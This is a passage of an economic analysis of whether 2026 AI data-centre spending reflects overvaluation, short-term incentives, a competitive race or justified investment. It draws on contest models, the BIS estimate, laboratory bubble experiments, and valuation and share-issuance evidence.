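Shareholders could in principle end short-term behaviour by tying managers' pay to ten-year results. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, 2006) explains why they may not want to. In its model, a share's price includes a premium for the chance to resell it to someone more optimistic, as it does for Ada and Ben.

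For example, a company might choose between a steady project worth $100 million and a showy one worth $90 million. Opinions about the showy project will swing so widely that today's shareholders expect to sell to optimists at a price that values it at $110 million. Shareholders who plan to sell prefer the showy project, and they can get it by tying the manager's pay to next year's share price. Overvaluation therefore gives shareholders a reason to tie pay to the short-term share price, which leads the manager to pick projects that people will disagree about, and this increases the overvaluation. Whoever holds the shares when the optimism ends bears the loss.

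This explanation assumes that share prices are too high, unlike the examples from Stein and from Bebchuk and Stole. It also depends on shareholders who intend to sell and can find a buyer. A heavily traded neocloud could have such shareholders, but this hardly fits a company whose founders plan to keep both their shares and control.

### A race between patient companies

In all four papers, managers or shareholders care about something that happens before the project has paid off. In a race, everyone can be patient and still spend too much.

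Suppose five equal companies compete for a market worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the other companies together spend Y, a company that spends x can expect

100 × x/(x + Y) − x

If the other four companies spend 16 each, Y is 64. If the fifth also spends 16, it has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth 20, so the company comes out 4 ahead. Spending 17 would raise its chance to 21% but leave it only 3.99 ahead, and spending 15 would also leave it 3.99 ahead. So 16 is its best choice. The others face the same choice, so none of them gains by changing, and together they spend 80.

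Each of the five companies is worth 4 before the race, and investors who understand the race pay exactly 4. Nobody has overpaid, but the industry has spent 80 to decide who gets a prize of 100 that would have existed anyway. After the money is spent, each company is worth 20, and when the winner emerges, the other four become worthless. Someone looking back at the share prices could easily call that a burst bubble.

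The companies would do better if they agreed to spend 1 each, which would leave each of them 19 ahead on average. But if four of them kept to the agreement and the fifth spent 16, the fifth would have an 80% chance of winning and would come out 64 ahead on average. Competition law would probably also forbid the agreement.

With n equal companies, total spending comes to 100 × (n − 1)/n, which is 50 for two companies and 90 for ten. The waste also depends on how much spending improves a company's chance of winning. If each company's chance depended on the square root of its spending, five companies would spend 8 each and waste 40 in total. If luck alone decided the winner, they would spend nothing.

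Patience can make the race worse. The prize of 100 might be a market worth $259 in ten years, discounted at 10% a year. Owners who accept a 5% return value the same market at $159 today, so each of the five companies would spend about $25 instead of $16. Tying managers' pay to ten-year results might therefore stop them from chasing next quarter's share price but increase what they spend on the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models how fast AI developers push ahead, also treats the rate at which developers discount the future, the contest itself, and the danger that each developer's haste creates for the rest as separate parts of the decision to race.

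Arindam Goswami's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes heavy investment as the dominant choice for any large AI company, and the result as a strategic trap that is not necessarily irrational. Strictly, a dominant choice is best whatever rivals do, and heavy spending doesn't meet that test in the simple contest. If the other four companies raise their total from 64 to 81, the fifth does best to cut its own spending from 16 to 9, and if they reach 100 it should stay out. With copying, a company spends more when its rivals do, as when Dev builds because Carla did. The four biggest spenders raised their combined plans for 2026 by as much as $100 billion during the year, which fits copying, or a shared belief that the prize had grown, better than it fits a fight over a fixed prize.

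Some of the spending may come from wanting to win for its own sake. People in laboratory contests often bid more than theory predicts. To find out why, Bruner, Cox and colleagues, in *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, had pairs of participants play as teams and read the messages in which they suggested bids to each other. The most reliable predictors of overbidding were participants' beliefs about rivals' bids and how much their messages stressed winning. The parallel with technology executives is only suggestive, because a chief executive with billions at stake has finance staff and a board.

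### A race to build something useful

Data centres do useful work as well as helping one company beat another, so in a better example the prize grows with spending. Suppose the industry's total revenue is 20√X, where X is the five companies' combined spending, and each company's share of revenue equals its share of spending. For simplicity, suppose also that customers pay exactly what the service is worth to them.

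| | Total spending | Total revenue | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the industry as a whole | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Five companies racing | 324 | 360 | 36 |

Each company in the race spends 64.8 and takes in 72, so all of them make money and their shares can be fairly priced. But the last 224 they spent between them brought in only 160. They overbuild because each counts customers taken from its rivals as a gain, although the industry gains nothing when customers switch.

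Companies overbuild less when customers buy much more computing as it gets cheaper, because new capacity then mostly serves new business. Otherwise, it mostly takes business from rivals and pushes down the price. If revenue grows with spending to the power of 0.8, instead of the square root used in the table, the race leads to about 2.5 times the best level of spending instead of 3.24 times.

Companies still overbuild in this version, even though none of them wins outright. If a company's owners don't mind the risk, a certain fifth of the revenue gives it the same reason to spend as a one-in-five chance of all of it. The companies overbuild because each one's spending takes business from its rivals.

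Companies may also spend to keep the business they have. Suppose a cloud business is worth $50 billion if it keeps up with its rivals and $30 billion if it doesn't, and keeping up costs $15 billion. The spending is worthwhile for its owners even if it brings in no new customers. Wang and Chen worry about this kind of defensive building. Their payback test requires AI revenue to cover each year's share of the building cost, the running costs and the cost of capital. This cloud company would fail the test while doing what is best for its shareholders, because the test doesn't count the business it would otherwise have lost. Across the industry, though, customers who leave one company mostly go to another, so it is better evidence of waste if all the companies fail the test together.

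### The BIS estimate

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul quantifies this for AI in *The AI investment race*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in July 2026. In his model, companies compete over time for a few dominant positions, which they can fund by borrowing and taking stakes in one another. He calibrated the model to match the real industry, using data from company accounts and publicly disclosed deals.

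Under what he calls a conservative baseline, the companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. If demand is less elastic, so that cheaper AI brings in fewer new customers, they invest about three times as much. If those ratios applied to the $740 billion planned for 2026, about $250 billion of it would be excess in the baseline and $490 billion in the second case. These are only rough estimates, since the ratios aren't specific to one year or to the four companies behind the plans.

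These estimates depend on the assumption that companies are in a race. The accounts and deals that help estimate the size of the excess don't show that a race is driving the spending. If companies are spending because they expect enough customers, a race model will still count some of that spending as waste.

The estimates also depend on how the efficient level is defined. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, as in the earlier case of five companies selling equally good tools. Society should then want more data centres than the industry's owners would choose if they acted together, and some of what looks like excess to the owners would be worth having. According to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* (2026), Rungcharoenkitkul called the possible demand "clearly vast" and thought it could warrant a good deal of new computing capacity.

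In *The AI investment race*, larger booms also lead to deeper busts, and only a strong improvement in what AI can produce sustains the boom. Rushing to commit money early makes a bust more likely. In a simple example, a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth either $150 million or $60 million, with equal odds, and the company will know which in a year. Building now is worth $5 million on average. Waiting is worth about $23 million, because the company can then build only in the good case. But if a rival that builds first will take all the customers, waiting is worth nothing, so the company builds now and has a 50% chance of losing $40 million.

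Debt makes the losses larger because AI hardware has few other uses. Suppose a neocloud owes $60 million on chips that would earn $70 million even in a weak market. If its payments fall due before the money comes in, it may have to sell the chips. The likely buyers are other AI companies, which are short of cash at the same time, so the chips might sell for only $40 million. The lender would lose $20 million and the owners would lose their entire investment, while a company without debt could have kept the chips and collected the $70 million. Economists call a forced sale like this a fire sale. The more companies have borrowed, the more of them have to sell at once.

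Trouble in one company can also spread to others. If a model developer can't pay for computing it has ordered, its cloud provider loses the revenue. A provider that owns part of the developer also loses some of its investment. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that stress could pass along chains of such links, especially in a more concentrated network.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the model to compare two futures, with total commitments over 2025–2030 ranging from about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In one, AI earns all the revenue that the companies hope for. In the other, it turns out half as productive and investors withdraw part of their funding. The industry's surplus after paying for construction and debt shrinks as commitments rise, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints. The report adds that shortages of power, chips and grid equipment may make overinvestment worse, because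 companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity before they know whether they will need it.

### Is there a prize worth racing for?

The BIS model assumes that a few companies will end up with most of the market. As of 2026, the market for AI models isn't that concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports that the largest provider had 19% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they pick. No other provider reached 16%. Model usage scored about 1,150 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. However, OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch models more than most developers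 do.

Developers' leads also don't seem to last. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), reports that openly available models consistently catch up with the best ones within months, though the institute expects companies to fight to protect their lead. *The Warring States Period*, a mid-2026 forum post for investors, counted five credible developers in the United States alone, after new models from Meta and SpaceX entered a contest that had seemed to be between OpenAI and Anthropic.

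If models stay interchangeable, competition will keep prices close to costs, and the prize will be much smaller than companies may be assuming. In the contest between five companies, reducing the prize from 100 to 20 would reduce the spending it justifies from 16 to 3.2 each. Companies that still spent 16 would be overbuilding because they had misjudged the market, which is a different problem from a race. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that interchangeable models will give the advantage to whoever can finance, build and run the infrastructure most cheaply. On that view, the race has moved from models to data centres, where size may matter more and three cloud companies already dominate.

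Customers may also find it hard to switch AI suppliers. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, consider several ways the market could develop and think the most likely is that businesses build their systems around one supplier's AI and stay with it even when something better comes along. According to *Lifespan of AI Chips*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, companies are forming customer relationships and signing multi-year contracts now, three to six years before the full cost of replacing chips appears in their accounts. If Kshirsagar and Chen are right, companies have much to gain from signing customers early, even if no model stays ahead for long. But this is a forecast, and most customers have not yet had to decide whether to switch.

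Companies overbuild if their spending takes customers from each other, as in the example with shared revenue, even if there is no single winner. Having a single winner matters more for how the race ends than for whether companies overbuild. If one company takes the market, the others may go bankrupt without repaying their loans. If five companies each took a fifth of the market, they would more likely earn disappointing returns for years.

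### Telling the explanations apart

The companies may also be right about how much computing customers will need. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) think the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their capital spending. They therefore ask how large a productivity boom would justify the investment, and set the size of the boom in their model to match the increase in investment projected through 2027.

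This is a sensible way to interpret the spending if companies invest for the returns. But managers who want to impress investors would also spend more, and so would companies in a race. In either case, the method would attribute too much of the spending to confidence in AI.

One way to test whether short-term incentives matter is to see whether building falls when people who would normally get paid early have to keep some money at risk. A site developer might have to put down a large deposit, or an executive might have to hold shares until a data centre has run for five years. If much of the building depends on early rewards, it should fall sharply. Companies in a race should mostly carry on, because they are already risking their own money for the long term. Companies that are right about demand should mostly carry on too.

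Racing is harder to tell apart from justified investment, because patient owners fund both. The clearest difference is whether the industry as a whole earns back its cost of capital, which takes years to find out. Long contracts can also be misleading. The BIS annual report notes that the outside firms building data centres for hyperscalers often have long leases with exit clauses, so a lease may protect the data centre's owner for only part of its term.

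The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one. More than one can be true at once, and the explanations may differ between layers of the industry.

| | Overvaluation | Short-term incentives | Race | Justified investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share prices** | Above fundamental value, so later returns are poor on average | Can be fair; may rise when a company announces a bigger budget | Can be fair; a company's shares fall when a rival pulls ahead | Fair; earnings grow as investors expected |
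| **Insider selling** | Heavy, if insiders know the price is too high | Heavy, as soon as the rules allow | Light, because the reward comes from winning | Ordinary, to pay taxes or spread risk |
| **Who holds the risk** | Whoever buys last | Lenders, later shareholders or customers, more than the people who decided to build | The racing companies and their long-term owners, plus lenders if they borrow | The builder, and lenders who charge enough for it |
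| **Contract length** | No clear prediction, since buyers count on reselling | Short, or easy to cancel, compared with the life of the building and its loans | Long and signed early, to secure chips, power and customers | Long enough to cover most of the cost, unless demand is already well established |
| **If early movers must put money at risk** | People who plan to resell drop out, but believers carry on | Building falls sharply | Little change | Little change |

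## Laboratory markets with short-horizon traders

Several of these explanations make predictions about overvaluation, which economists can measure directly in a laboratory market because they set the payments on each share. They can also test whether short horizons push prices away from value by choosing which traders may hold a share to the end and which have to sell early.

### A share with a falling value

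Most later studies copy the market design in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988). Participants start with cash and shares and trade for 15 periods, or 30 in some sessions. At the end of each period, every share pays the same random dividend, and everyone knows the probability of each possible amount.

If the dividend is equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, it averages 24 cents. A share that becomes worthless after the fifteenth payment then has a fundamental value of $3.60 in the first period, $3.36 in the second and 24 cents in the last. In 14 of the 22 experiments, prices rose well above fundamental value and then crashed towards it. Experimental economists call this a bubble, whether or not the buyers planned to resell.

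The theories of resale have trouble explaining this result. Everyone knows the last date, which rules out a rational bubble, and unlike Ada and Ben, the traders have no reason to disagree about the dividends. But they may still be unsure how others will trade. Someone might pay $4 for a share worth $3 because they expect a less careful buyer to pay $5. Smith and colleagues concluded that giving traders the same information was not enough to give them the same expectations, which they had to learn by trading together.

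They also found that demand in one period helped to predict the price in the next, even though it contained no information about dividends. When bids to buy and offers to sell were in balance, the price tended to fall by about one expected dividend in the next period, as it should, but when bids outnumbered offers, it tended to fall by less or rise.

### Paying traders a price instead of a dividend

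All the traders in that market could hold their shares to the end. *Price Bubbles Sans Dividend Anchors* (Hirota and Sunder, 2007) compared such traders with others who had to leave early. Its 11 sessions used a simpler share that paid a single dividend at the end of its life. Investors knew their own dividend and the range of possible dividends for others, but not what each of the others would receive.

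In the five long-horizon sessions, trading ran for 15 periods and the investors then collected their dividends. Prices converged on fundamental value in four of these sessions. In the other, the price reached 320 in the fourth period, although participants knew that no dividend could exceed 300. One participant sold shares at a price of 1 in the last period, having forgotten that a dividend was coming. Hirota and Sunder attribute this bubble to participants who misunderstood the instructions.

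In the six short-horizon sessions, the dividend was due after period 30, but participants could tell that the session would end before then. They had signed up for two to three hours, had already spent an hour and a half on instructions and practice, and would have needed at least two more hours for 30 periods. When the session stopped early, each share paid the average price that a separate group, the predictors, expected for the next period. The predictors earned more the closer their forecasts came to the actual price.

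A share pays about what everyone expects its price to be, whether that is 80 or 700. Prices in these sessions lost their connection to the dividend and could settle at almost any level. In one session, predictions stayed around 83 nearly throughout. In another, prices rose sharply in the fourth period, when one investor made 15 of the 30 purchases and spent almost nine-tenths of their cash, at roughly 700 points a share.

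Investors who expect to be paid a price seem to project recent prices forward, while investors who expect a dividend work backwards from it. The dividend's effect in long sessions was significant at the 1% level, but only at about the 6% level once Hirota and Sunder allowed for differences between individual sessions.

The short-horizon sessions also differ from a real share market in who pays when the price is too high. In a real market, an investor who sells needs a buyer, and the buyer loses if the price was too high. In these sessions the experimenters paid, so investors could all gain from a high price at once. Participants in one early session earned an average of $138 for three hours. To save money, Hirota and Sunder paid participants in the last four short-horizon sessions according to how they did relative to others, which removed that shared gain.

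### Selling to the next generation

A fairer test ends with an investor who collects the dividends. Hirota, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Speculation, money supply and price indeterminacy in financial markets*, ran markets in which speculators bought and sold shares but never received a dividend, and dividend collectors held the shares when they paid. While only speculators were in the market, prices were more volatile and further from fundamental value. The mispricing also grew with the number of times a share still had to change hands before it paid a dividend.

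This makes sense if each resale adds a layer of guesswork. A speculator who will sell to a dividend collector has to guess only what the dividend is worth to that buyer, but one with three more sales to come has to guess what the next buyer will guess about a later buyer's guess. An earlier version of the study, *Investment Horizons and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets* (Hirota, Huber and colleagues, 2015), held the share's life fixed and shortened the time each investor could keep it, and again the gap between price and value grew.

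Short-horizon traders pushed prices above fundamental value when the experimenters had put a lot of money into the market, and below it when money was scarce, so short horizons did not consistently produce overvaluation. The 2018 version, *Speculation and Price Indeterminacy in Financial Markets*, described the mispricing as probably strategic rather than irrational. That would fit traders who understand the fundamental value but care more about what the next person will pay.

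In *Double Bubbles In Assets Markets With Multiple Generations*, Deck, Porter and Smith (2014) varied the amount of money and the group of traders within a single market. They ran four sessions with 18 students each. A share paid an average of 24 cents in each of 25 periods, so its value fell from $6.00 to 24 cents. Six students could trade in periods 1 to 10, six more in periods 6 to 20 and the last six in periods 16 to 25. Students got nothing for any shares they still held after their last period.

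The first group could collect at most ten dividends, worth $2.40 on average, and had to sell to the second group to get more. For the first five periods, when only the first group could trade, shares traded well below fundamental value in every session. These traders had $90 between them, plus any dividends they collected, and the shares were worth $108. The second group then arrived with cash, and in period 6 the two groups together had more than three times as much cash as the shares were worth.

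Prices rose above fundamental value in three of the four sessions when the second group entered, and fell back as the first group left. The same happened in all four sessions when the third group entered. For each rise and fall, the table shows the average gap between price and fundamental value, in either direction, as a percentage of average value.

| Session | First rise and fall | Second rise and fall |
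|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% (price stayed below value) | 27% |
| 2 | 87% | 129% |
| 3 | 122% | 165% |
| 4 | 48% | 194% |

Four sessions are not many, but Deck and colleagues calculate that random price changes would match the pattern this closely less than once in a thousand tries. The cause is less clear, because each new group brought fresh cash, new people and a later exit date at the same time. The newcomers also owned no shares and may have wanted some, while the people leaving had to sell.

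Keeping prices near fundamental value may require only some investors to look further ahead. Evans, Hommes, McGough and colleagues (2022) had participants forecast prices over different horizons in markets where the forecasts affected the price. Prices drifted far from fundamental value for long stretches when all participants forecast over short horizons, but converged to it when even a modest share forecast over long horizons.

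The reason is partly that discounting shrinks errors in forecasts of distant prices. Suppose investors require 5% a period and someone overestimates the resale price by $10. The mistake adds $9.52 to what they will pay today if they plan to sell next period, $6.14 if they plan to sell after ten periods, and only $2.31 after thirty. In a short-horizon market, almost all of a forecasting error therefore enters today's price, which then seems to confirm the forecast. Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed with each other more, so they were less likely to converge on the same wrong forecast.

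This is moderately reassuring about the largest technology companies, where founders and funds that expect to hold for years own many of the shares, but less so where nearly everyone plans to sell. In *The Creation and Control of Speculative Bubbles in a Laboratory Setting*, Ang, Diavatopoulos and Schwarz shortened traders' horizons with tournament pay, which rewards people for outperforming the others, much as a fund manager's bonus can. They observed bubbles both in markets of speculative traders and in markets that mixed speculative and conservative traders.

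### Overpricing without resale

Traders can overpay even when they have no chance to resell. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), as described in the review by Deck and colleagues, ran a version of the 1988 market in which some participants could only buy and others could only sell, so buyers could earn nothing from a share except dividends. Prices still stayed above fundamental value in all three sessions, by varying amounts. A bubble in the 1988 design is therefore not by itself evidence of speculation.

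Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012), in *Thar she bursts*, looked for the source of the mistake by varying whether the share's value declined or stayed constant, and whether the cash in the market rose relative to the value of the shares. In the 1988 design, the ratio of cash to share value rises quickly because each dividend adds cash while the share loses value. By the last period of the earlier example, a share has paid out about $3.36 and is worth 24 cents.

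Mispricing was high when the asset's value declined, and prices were too high on average when the cash ratio also rose. A questionnaire showed that many participants expected the value to stay constant. When the experimenters described the asset as shares in a gold mine that would run out, instead of as "stocks", participants understood it better, and mispricing and overvaluation fell significantly.

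Much of the classic laboratory bubble may therefore come from people misunderstanding an unusual asset that loses value on a schedule. Ordinary shares don't do this, but AI chips do, so a buyer who assumes that a chip will always earn the same rent is making a similar mistake, although a cloud company's accountants track the chip's loss of value.

Confusion doesn't explain everything, however. Deck and colleagues quizzed their students on the declining value before trading began and displayed the current value on a screen in every period, and prices still rose far above it. Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2017), in *Cash inflow and trading horizon in asset markets*, ran 36 markets in which the value stayed constant, and found bubbles and crashes only when new cash flowed in and trading also went on for a long time. Horizon in their study means how long the market runs, not how long anyone holds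 a share, so the results support the role of money but not that of short-horizon investors.

The confusion findings are a weaker objection to Hirota and Sunder. Their share paid a single dividend at the end, which left participants much less to be confused about. According to the review by Deck and colleagues, a single final payment almost entirely eliminates bubbles, even with beginners. Bubbles were mostly absent from Hirota and Sunder's long-horizon sessions, but prices moved away from the share's value when investors were paid a price instead of the dividend. Confusion may have made the mispricing worse, but confused participants were presumably about as common in both kinds of session.

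Laboratory markets can also underprice assets. In *Experimental Asset Markets with an Indefinite Horizon* (Duffy, Jiang and Xie, 2019), people traded an asset with no fixed final period, and prices averaged more than 40% below fundamental value. Uncertainty about how long trading would last had no significant effect.

### What experience changes

When the same people trade in the 1988 market again, the bubbles shrink, and by about the third session prices are close to fundamental value. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, reviewed the experiments up to 2003 and found that shared experience within a group was the only treatment that reliably brought prices close to fundamental value. Later studies found that better instructions could also reduce bubbles somewhat.

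The forecasts that Deck and colleagues collected suggest why. Students who had not yet traded based their predictions almost entirely on the last price. Each extra dollar in that price raised their forecasts by 82 to 96 cents, and they gave no significant weight to the fundamental value shown on their screens. After trading, they also took fundamental value into account. With experience, people seem to learn that other traders will eventually return to fundamental value.

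It is unclear how far this carries over to AI shares. Many investors remember the dot-com crash, but real markets never repeat with the same asset and the same people, and new investors enter each year. Experienced traders might also ride a bubble if they know that others are inexperienced, as the informed traders do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

These markets run for hours, mostly with students. Deck and colleagues paid participants an average of $52 and allowed neither borrowing nor short selling, while neoclouds borrow heavily and investors can bet against Nvidia. The experimenter also tells participants the odds of every dividend. Analysts of AI companies have to estimate them, which leaves more room for disagreement but also rewards research that would have no use in a laboratory. The experiments are therefore good evidence that shorter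 horizons can weaken the link between prices and value when other things are equal, but they tell us little about the size of the effect in a real market.

These experiments also provide much more evidence about overvaluation than about overinvestment. In *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, participants traded shares in a firm whose dividends came from its profits in a second laboratory market, where it sold a product. A profit-maximising robot or a human participant ran the firm. Bubbles still appeared, so they don't depend on randomly drawn dividends.

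But in most of these markets the number of shares is fixed. Deck and colleagues' market had 18 shares throughout, so nobody could issue more when the price rose far above value. An AI company whose shares are too expensive can sell more of them, which may bring the price down sooner than in the laboratory, but any data centres it builds with the money will still be there after the price falls.

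## Share prices, new share issues and investor surveys

The students in Deck and colleagues' experiment could see a share's fundamental value on a screen while they traded. Investors in AI companies can't, so they compare share prices with things they can measure, such as profits, sales of new shares and what other investors expect. As of early December 2026, most of these comparisons suggest that AI shares, and US shares in general, are expensive. How expensive they look varies by comparison, and some of the most striking figures depend on one or two companies.

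### Two ratios for the same index

A price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. The cyclically adjusted version (CAPE) uses the average inflation-adjusted profit of the past ten years, so that one unusual year doesn't distort it. A forward ratio uses the profit analysts forecast for the next twelve months.

*AI Bubble*, by the finance professors Landoni and Wang (2025, updated October 2026), gives both ratios for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The index's CAPE was 41.07 on 1 October, not far from the record. Its forward ratio was 19.0 on 16 October, slightly below its average for the past five years (19.8) and the past ten (19.1).

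The older figures in the table come from Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial bubbles, who wrote the second half of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) for the investment firm GMO.

| Date | CAPE of the US market |
|---|---|
| Average since 1880 | 17.6 |
| Shortly before the crash of October 1929 | 32.6 |
| Early 2000 | 43.5 |
| Late 2021 | 38.6 |
| November 2025 | 39.2 |
| 1 October 2026 | 41.1 |

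Both October ratios use nearly the same price, so they differ because of the profit figures they use. Analysts expect the companies in the index to earn about 2.2 times their ten-year average over the next year (41.07 divided by 19.0). Some gap is normal, since a company whose profits grow by 4% a year after inflation will earn about 1.23 times its ten-year average next year. If forecasts for the S&P 500 were also 1.23 times the average, its forward ratio would be about 33 instead of 19.0.

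Which ratio is the better guide therefore depends on whether the recent jump in profits lasts. If it does, $100 of shares earns about $5.30 of profit a year, and more as profits grow. If profits fall back to their ten-year average, the figure is about $2.40.

CAPE is a poor guide to a company that AI has transformed, because most of the ten years of earnings it averages came before the boom. Nvidia's forward ratio was about 18 in mid-October, lower than the index's, so its shares looked cheaper than the average company's to anyone who trusted the forecasts. Landoni and Wang also point out that, when they first wrote in 2025, the S&P 500 without the big technology companies looked even more expensive on some measures. High prices at the time therefore had causes besides enthusiasm for AI.

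### Profits that a boom creates

Profit forecasts for next year may be accurate but misleading, because building data centres raises reported profits before the data centres earn anything. For example, a cloud company might pay $60 billion for chips that cost the chip designer $20 billion to supply. The designer reports a $40 billion profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its cost over the chips' six-year useful life and charges only $10 billion against this year's profit. Together they report $30 billion more profit this year than they would have without the sale. The cloud company charges the other $50 billion over the next five years, when the chips need to be bringing in money from customers.

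As long as purchases keep growing, new sales more than cover the costs of earlier purchases, which raises the index's total profit. If purchases stopped, those costs would reduce it. A forward price-to-earnings ratio of 19 doesn't distinguish between profits from AI's users and profits from other companies' capital spending.

Investment gains also lower some price-earnings ratios by raising reported profits. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of income from outside their normal business, largely paper gains on holdings that are hard to sell. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an estimate that this income raised the whole index's profits for the quarter by about 12%, and that profit growth would otherwise have been close to its five-year average of 16%. A ratio of 25 based on profits raised by 12% would be 28 without the gains. CAPE hardly changes, because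 one quarter is a fortieth of the ten years it covers. Ratios based on forecast profits should also change little, because analysts don't generally forecast such gains.

Forecasts for longer periods are harder to defend. Owen Lamont, a former finance professor who manages money at Acadian Asset Management, calculated in June that analysts expected the S&P 500's profits to grow 20.2% a year over the long term, compared with 18.6% at the peak in 2000. Since 1985, analysts have predicted growth of about 13% a year on average, while profits have grown about 7%, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm*.

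A rough calculation shows how much the difference matters. It assumes that a company earns $5 a share now, pays no dividends and will trade at 20 times its profit in five years, and that investors require a return of 10% a year.

| Yearly profit growth for five years | Profit in year five | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2%, as analysts forecast | $12.55 | $156 |
| 14.2%, if they are as far out as usual | $9.71 | $121 |
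| 7%, the average since 1985 | $7.01 | $87 |

If analysts are as overoptimistic as they have been on average, a buyer who trusts their forecasts pays 29% too much. The usual error may not apply this time, because profits from AI have been growing very quickly and the forty-year average includes several recessions. But the forecast most like today's came in 2000, and Lamont called the current optimism "yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999".

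In *Valuing AI*, GMO co-founder Jeremy Grantham argues that investors tend to pay a high multiple for profits that are already unusually high, as though good times will last. The US market traded at only 7.5 times depressed earnings in December 1974, but at 35 times record earnings in March 2000.

### GMO's rule about trends

GMO calls something a bubble when its price, after inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. If prices followed a bell curve around the trend, this would happen about one year in 44. This definition is looser than overvaluation sustained by resale because it does not depend on future payments or buyers' plans.

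GMO found more than 300 such episodes across many kinds of assets. Grantham writes that prices in large developed stock markets always fell back to the old trend, as they did after 1929, 1972 and 2000. The one exception is the US market since its December 2021 peak. The S&P 500 fell by 25% in 2022 and the seven largest technology companies by almost half, but then prices recovered. Grantham thinks ChatGPT interrupted the fall and expects the rest to come eventually.

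A less pessimistic reading of the same exception is that the trend has shifted. Companies may now earn a permanently larger share of national income, or investors may require lower returns than they did in 1950. Either change would raise fundamental value, and ordinary prices would then look like a bubble against the old trend line for decades. The record before 2021 is strong evidence against such explanations, but it consists of only a handful of crashes in the largest markets.

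Chancellor, in his half of the paper, concludes that the United States is in both a stock market bubble and an AI bubble, and that most investors will eventually suffer very large losses. Grantham agreed about the bubble in January but said the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares, had not yet appeared. In May, according to Fortune (2026), he called the economy's reliance on AI spending "terra incognita" but did not tell investors to get out, as he had in July 2008.

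In a March note, GMO (2026) compared investment by non-financial S&P 500 companies since 1985 with the market's later returns and found that high investment tended to come before low returns. Similar results from other countries make this more convincing, though the US data contain only a few big investment booms. The pattern could arise because companies overinvest when their shares are overvalued, or because they rationally invest more when investors require lower returns.

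### Lamont's four signs

Lamont looks for signs of a bubble that don't depend on one estimate of fundamental value. In Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, he lists four, which he calls the four horsemen of the bubble apocalypse:

- Overvaluation, when prices are unreasonably high by historical standards and in the opinion of experts.
- Bubble beliefs, when unusually many investors think that prices are too high but will probably rise further.
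- Issuance, when companies sell unusually many new shares, either in first listings (IPOs) or later, and buy back few of their own.
- Inflows, when unusually many new people start investing.

The second sign is close to the strict definition of a bubble, since it describes people who plan to sell to someone else at a higher price. The third relies on executives knowing more than outsiders about what their company's shares are worth. Executives almost always say the shares are cheap, so Lamont, in *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, suggests watching what they do instead. Nvidia, for example, should buy back its shares if its chief executive thinks they are cheap and sell more if he thinks they are expensive. Lamont accepts that companies also sell shares for other reasons.

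In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *'We're not in a bubble yet'*, published on 1 February 2026, Lamont said that three of the signs were present but that companies were not selling shares. He said US companies had bought back about $1 trillion of their own shares in a year. High prices alone didn't persuade him that there was a bubble. CAPE was about 40, compared with more than 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. He had also learned to be careful about timing, because the S&P 500 doubled after he published research in 1996 arguing that the market was overvalued.

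By June Lamont was more worried, mainly because share returns varied so widely. His monthly measure of the spread of returns across companies in the world market has averaged 7.6% since 1995. It was 15.0% in April 2026 and 15.6% in May, and only December 1999 and February 2000 were higher. In May the memory-chip maker Micron rose by 87.8% and its Korean rival SK Hynix by 78.6%. Each had made up less than 1% of the world index at the start of the month, but together they produced 17% of its 5.2% gain. Returns would be expected to vary widely if opinions about AI were swinging wildly, as in Scheinkman and Xiong's model, but also if investors were learning real news about which companies would profit. Lamont said it could be either, and did not yet call it a bubble.

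In July he and Jay Ritter, a University of Florida economist who studies IPOs, both told Goldman Sachs that there was no IPO wave yet. IPOs had raised a record amount of money, but the number of companies going public was modest. About 100 operating companies a year had gone public since the dot-com crash, compared with more than 300 a year in the 1980s and 1990s.

In November Lamont put the chance that the US stock market was already in an AI bubble at 70%. "I think we basically have all four horsemen now," he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*. He also thought the case for overvaluation had strengthened because long-term interest rates had risen by about one percentage point after inflation. Such a rise greatly lowers the value of shares whose payments are far off. In the earlier example of a share whose payments grow by 5% a year, raising the required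 return from 8% to 9% cuts the value by a quarter.

### Why companies are selling

Lamont changed his mind mainly because of the issuance figures, which vary greatly depending on how they are counted. The first four rows of the table show his figures, and the last row includes only the $75 billion that SpaceX raised from investors.

| Twelve months to | US companies' net sales of shares |
|---|---|
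| November 2024 | –$397 billion (net buybacks) |
| November 2025 | –$69 billion (net buybacks) |
| November 2026, with SpaceX at its full market value | $2.4 trillion |
| November 2026, without SpaceX | $192 billion |
| November 2026, with the cash SpaceX raised | $267 billion |

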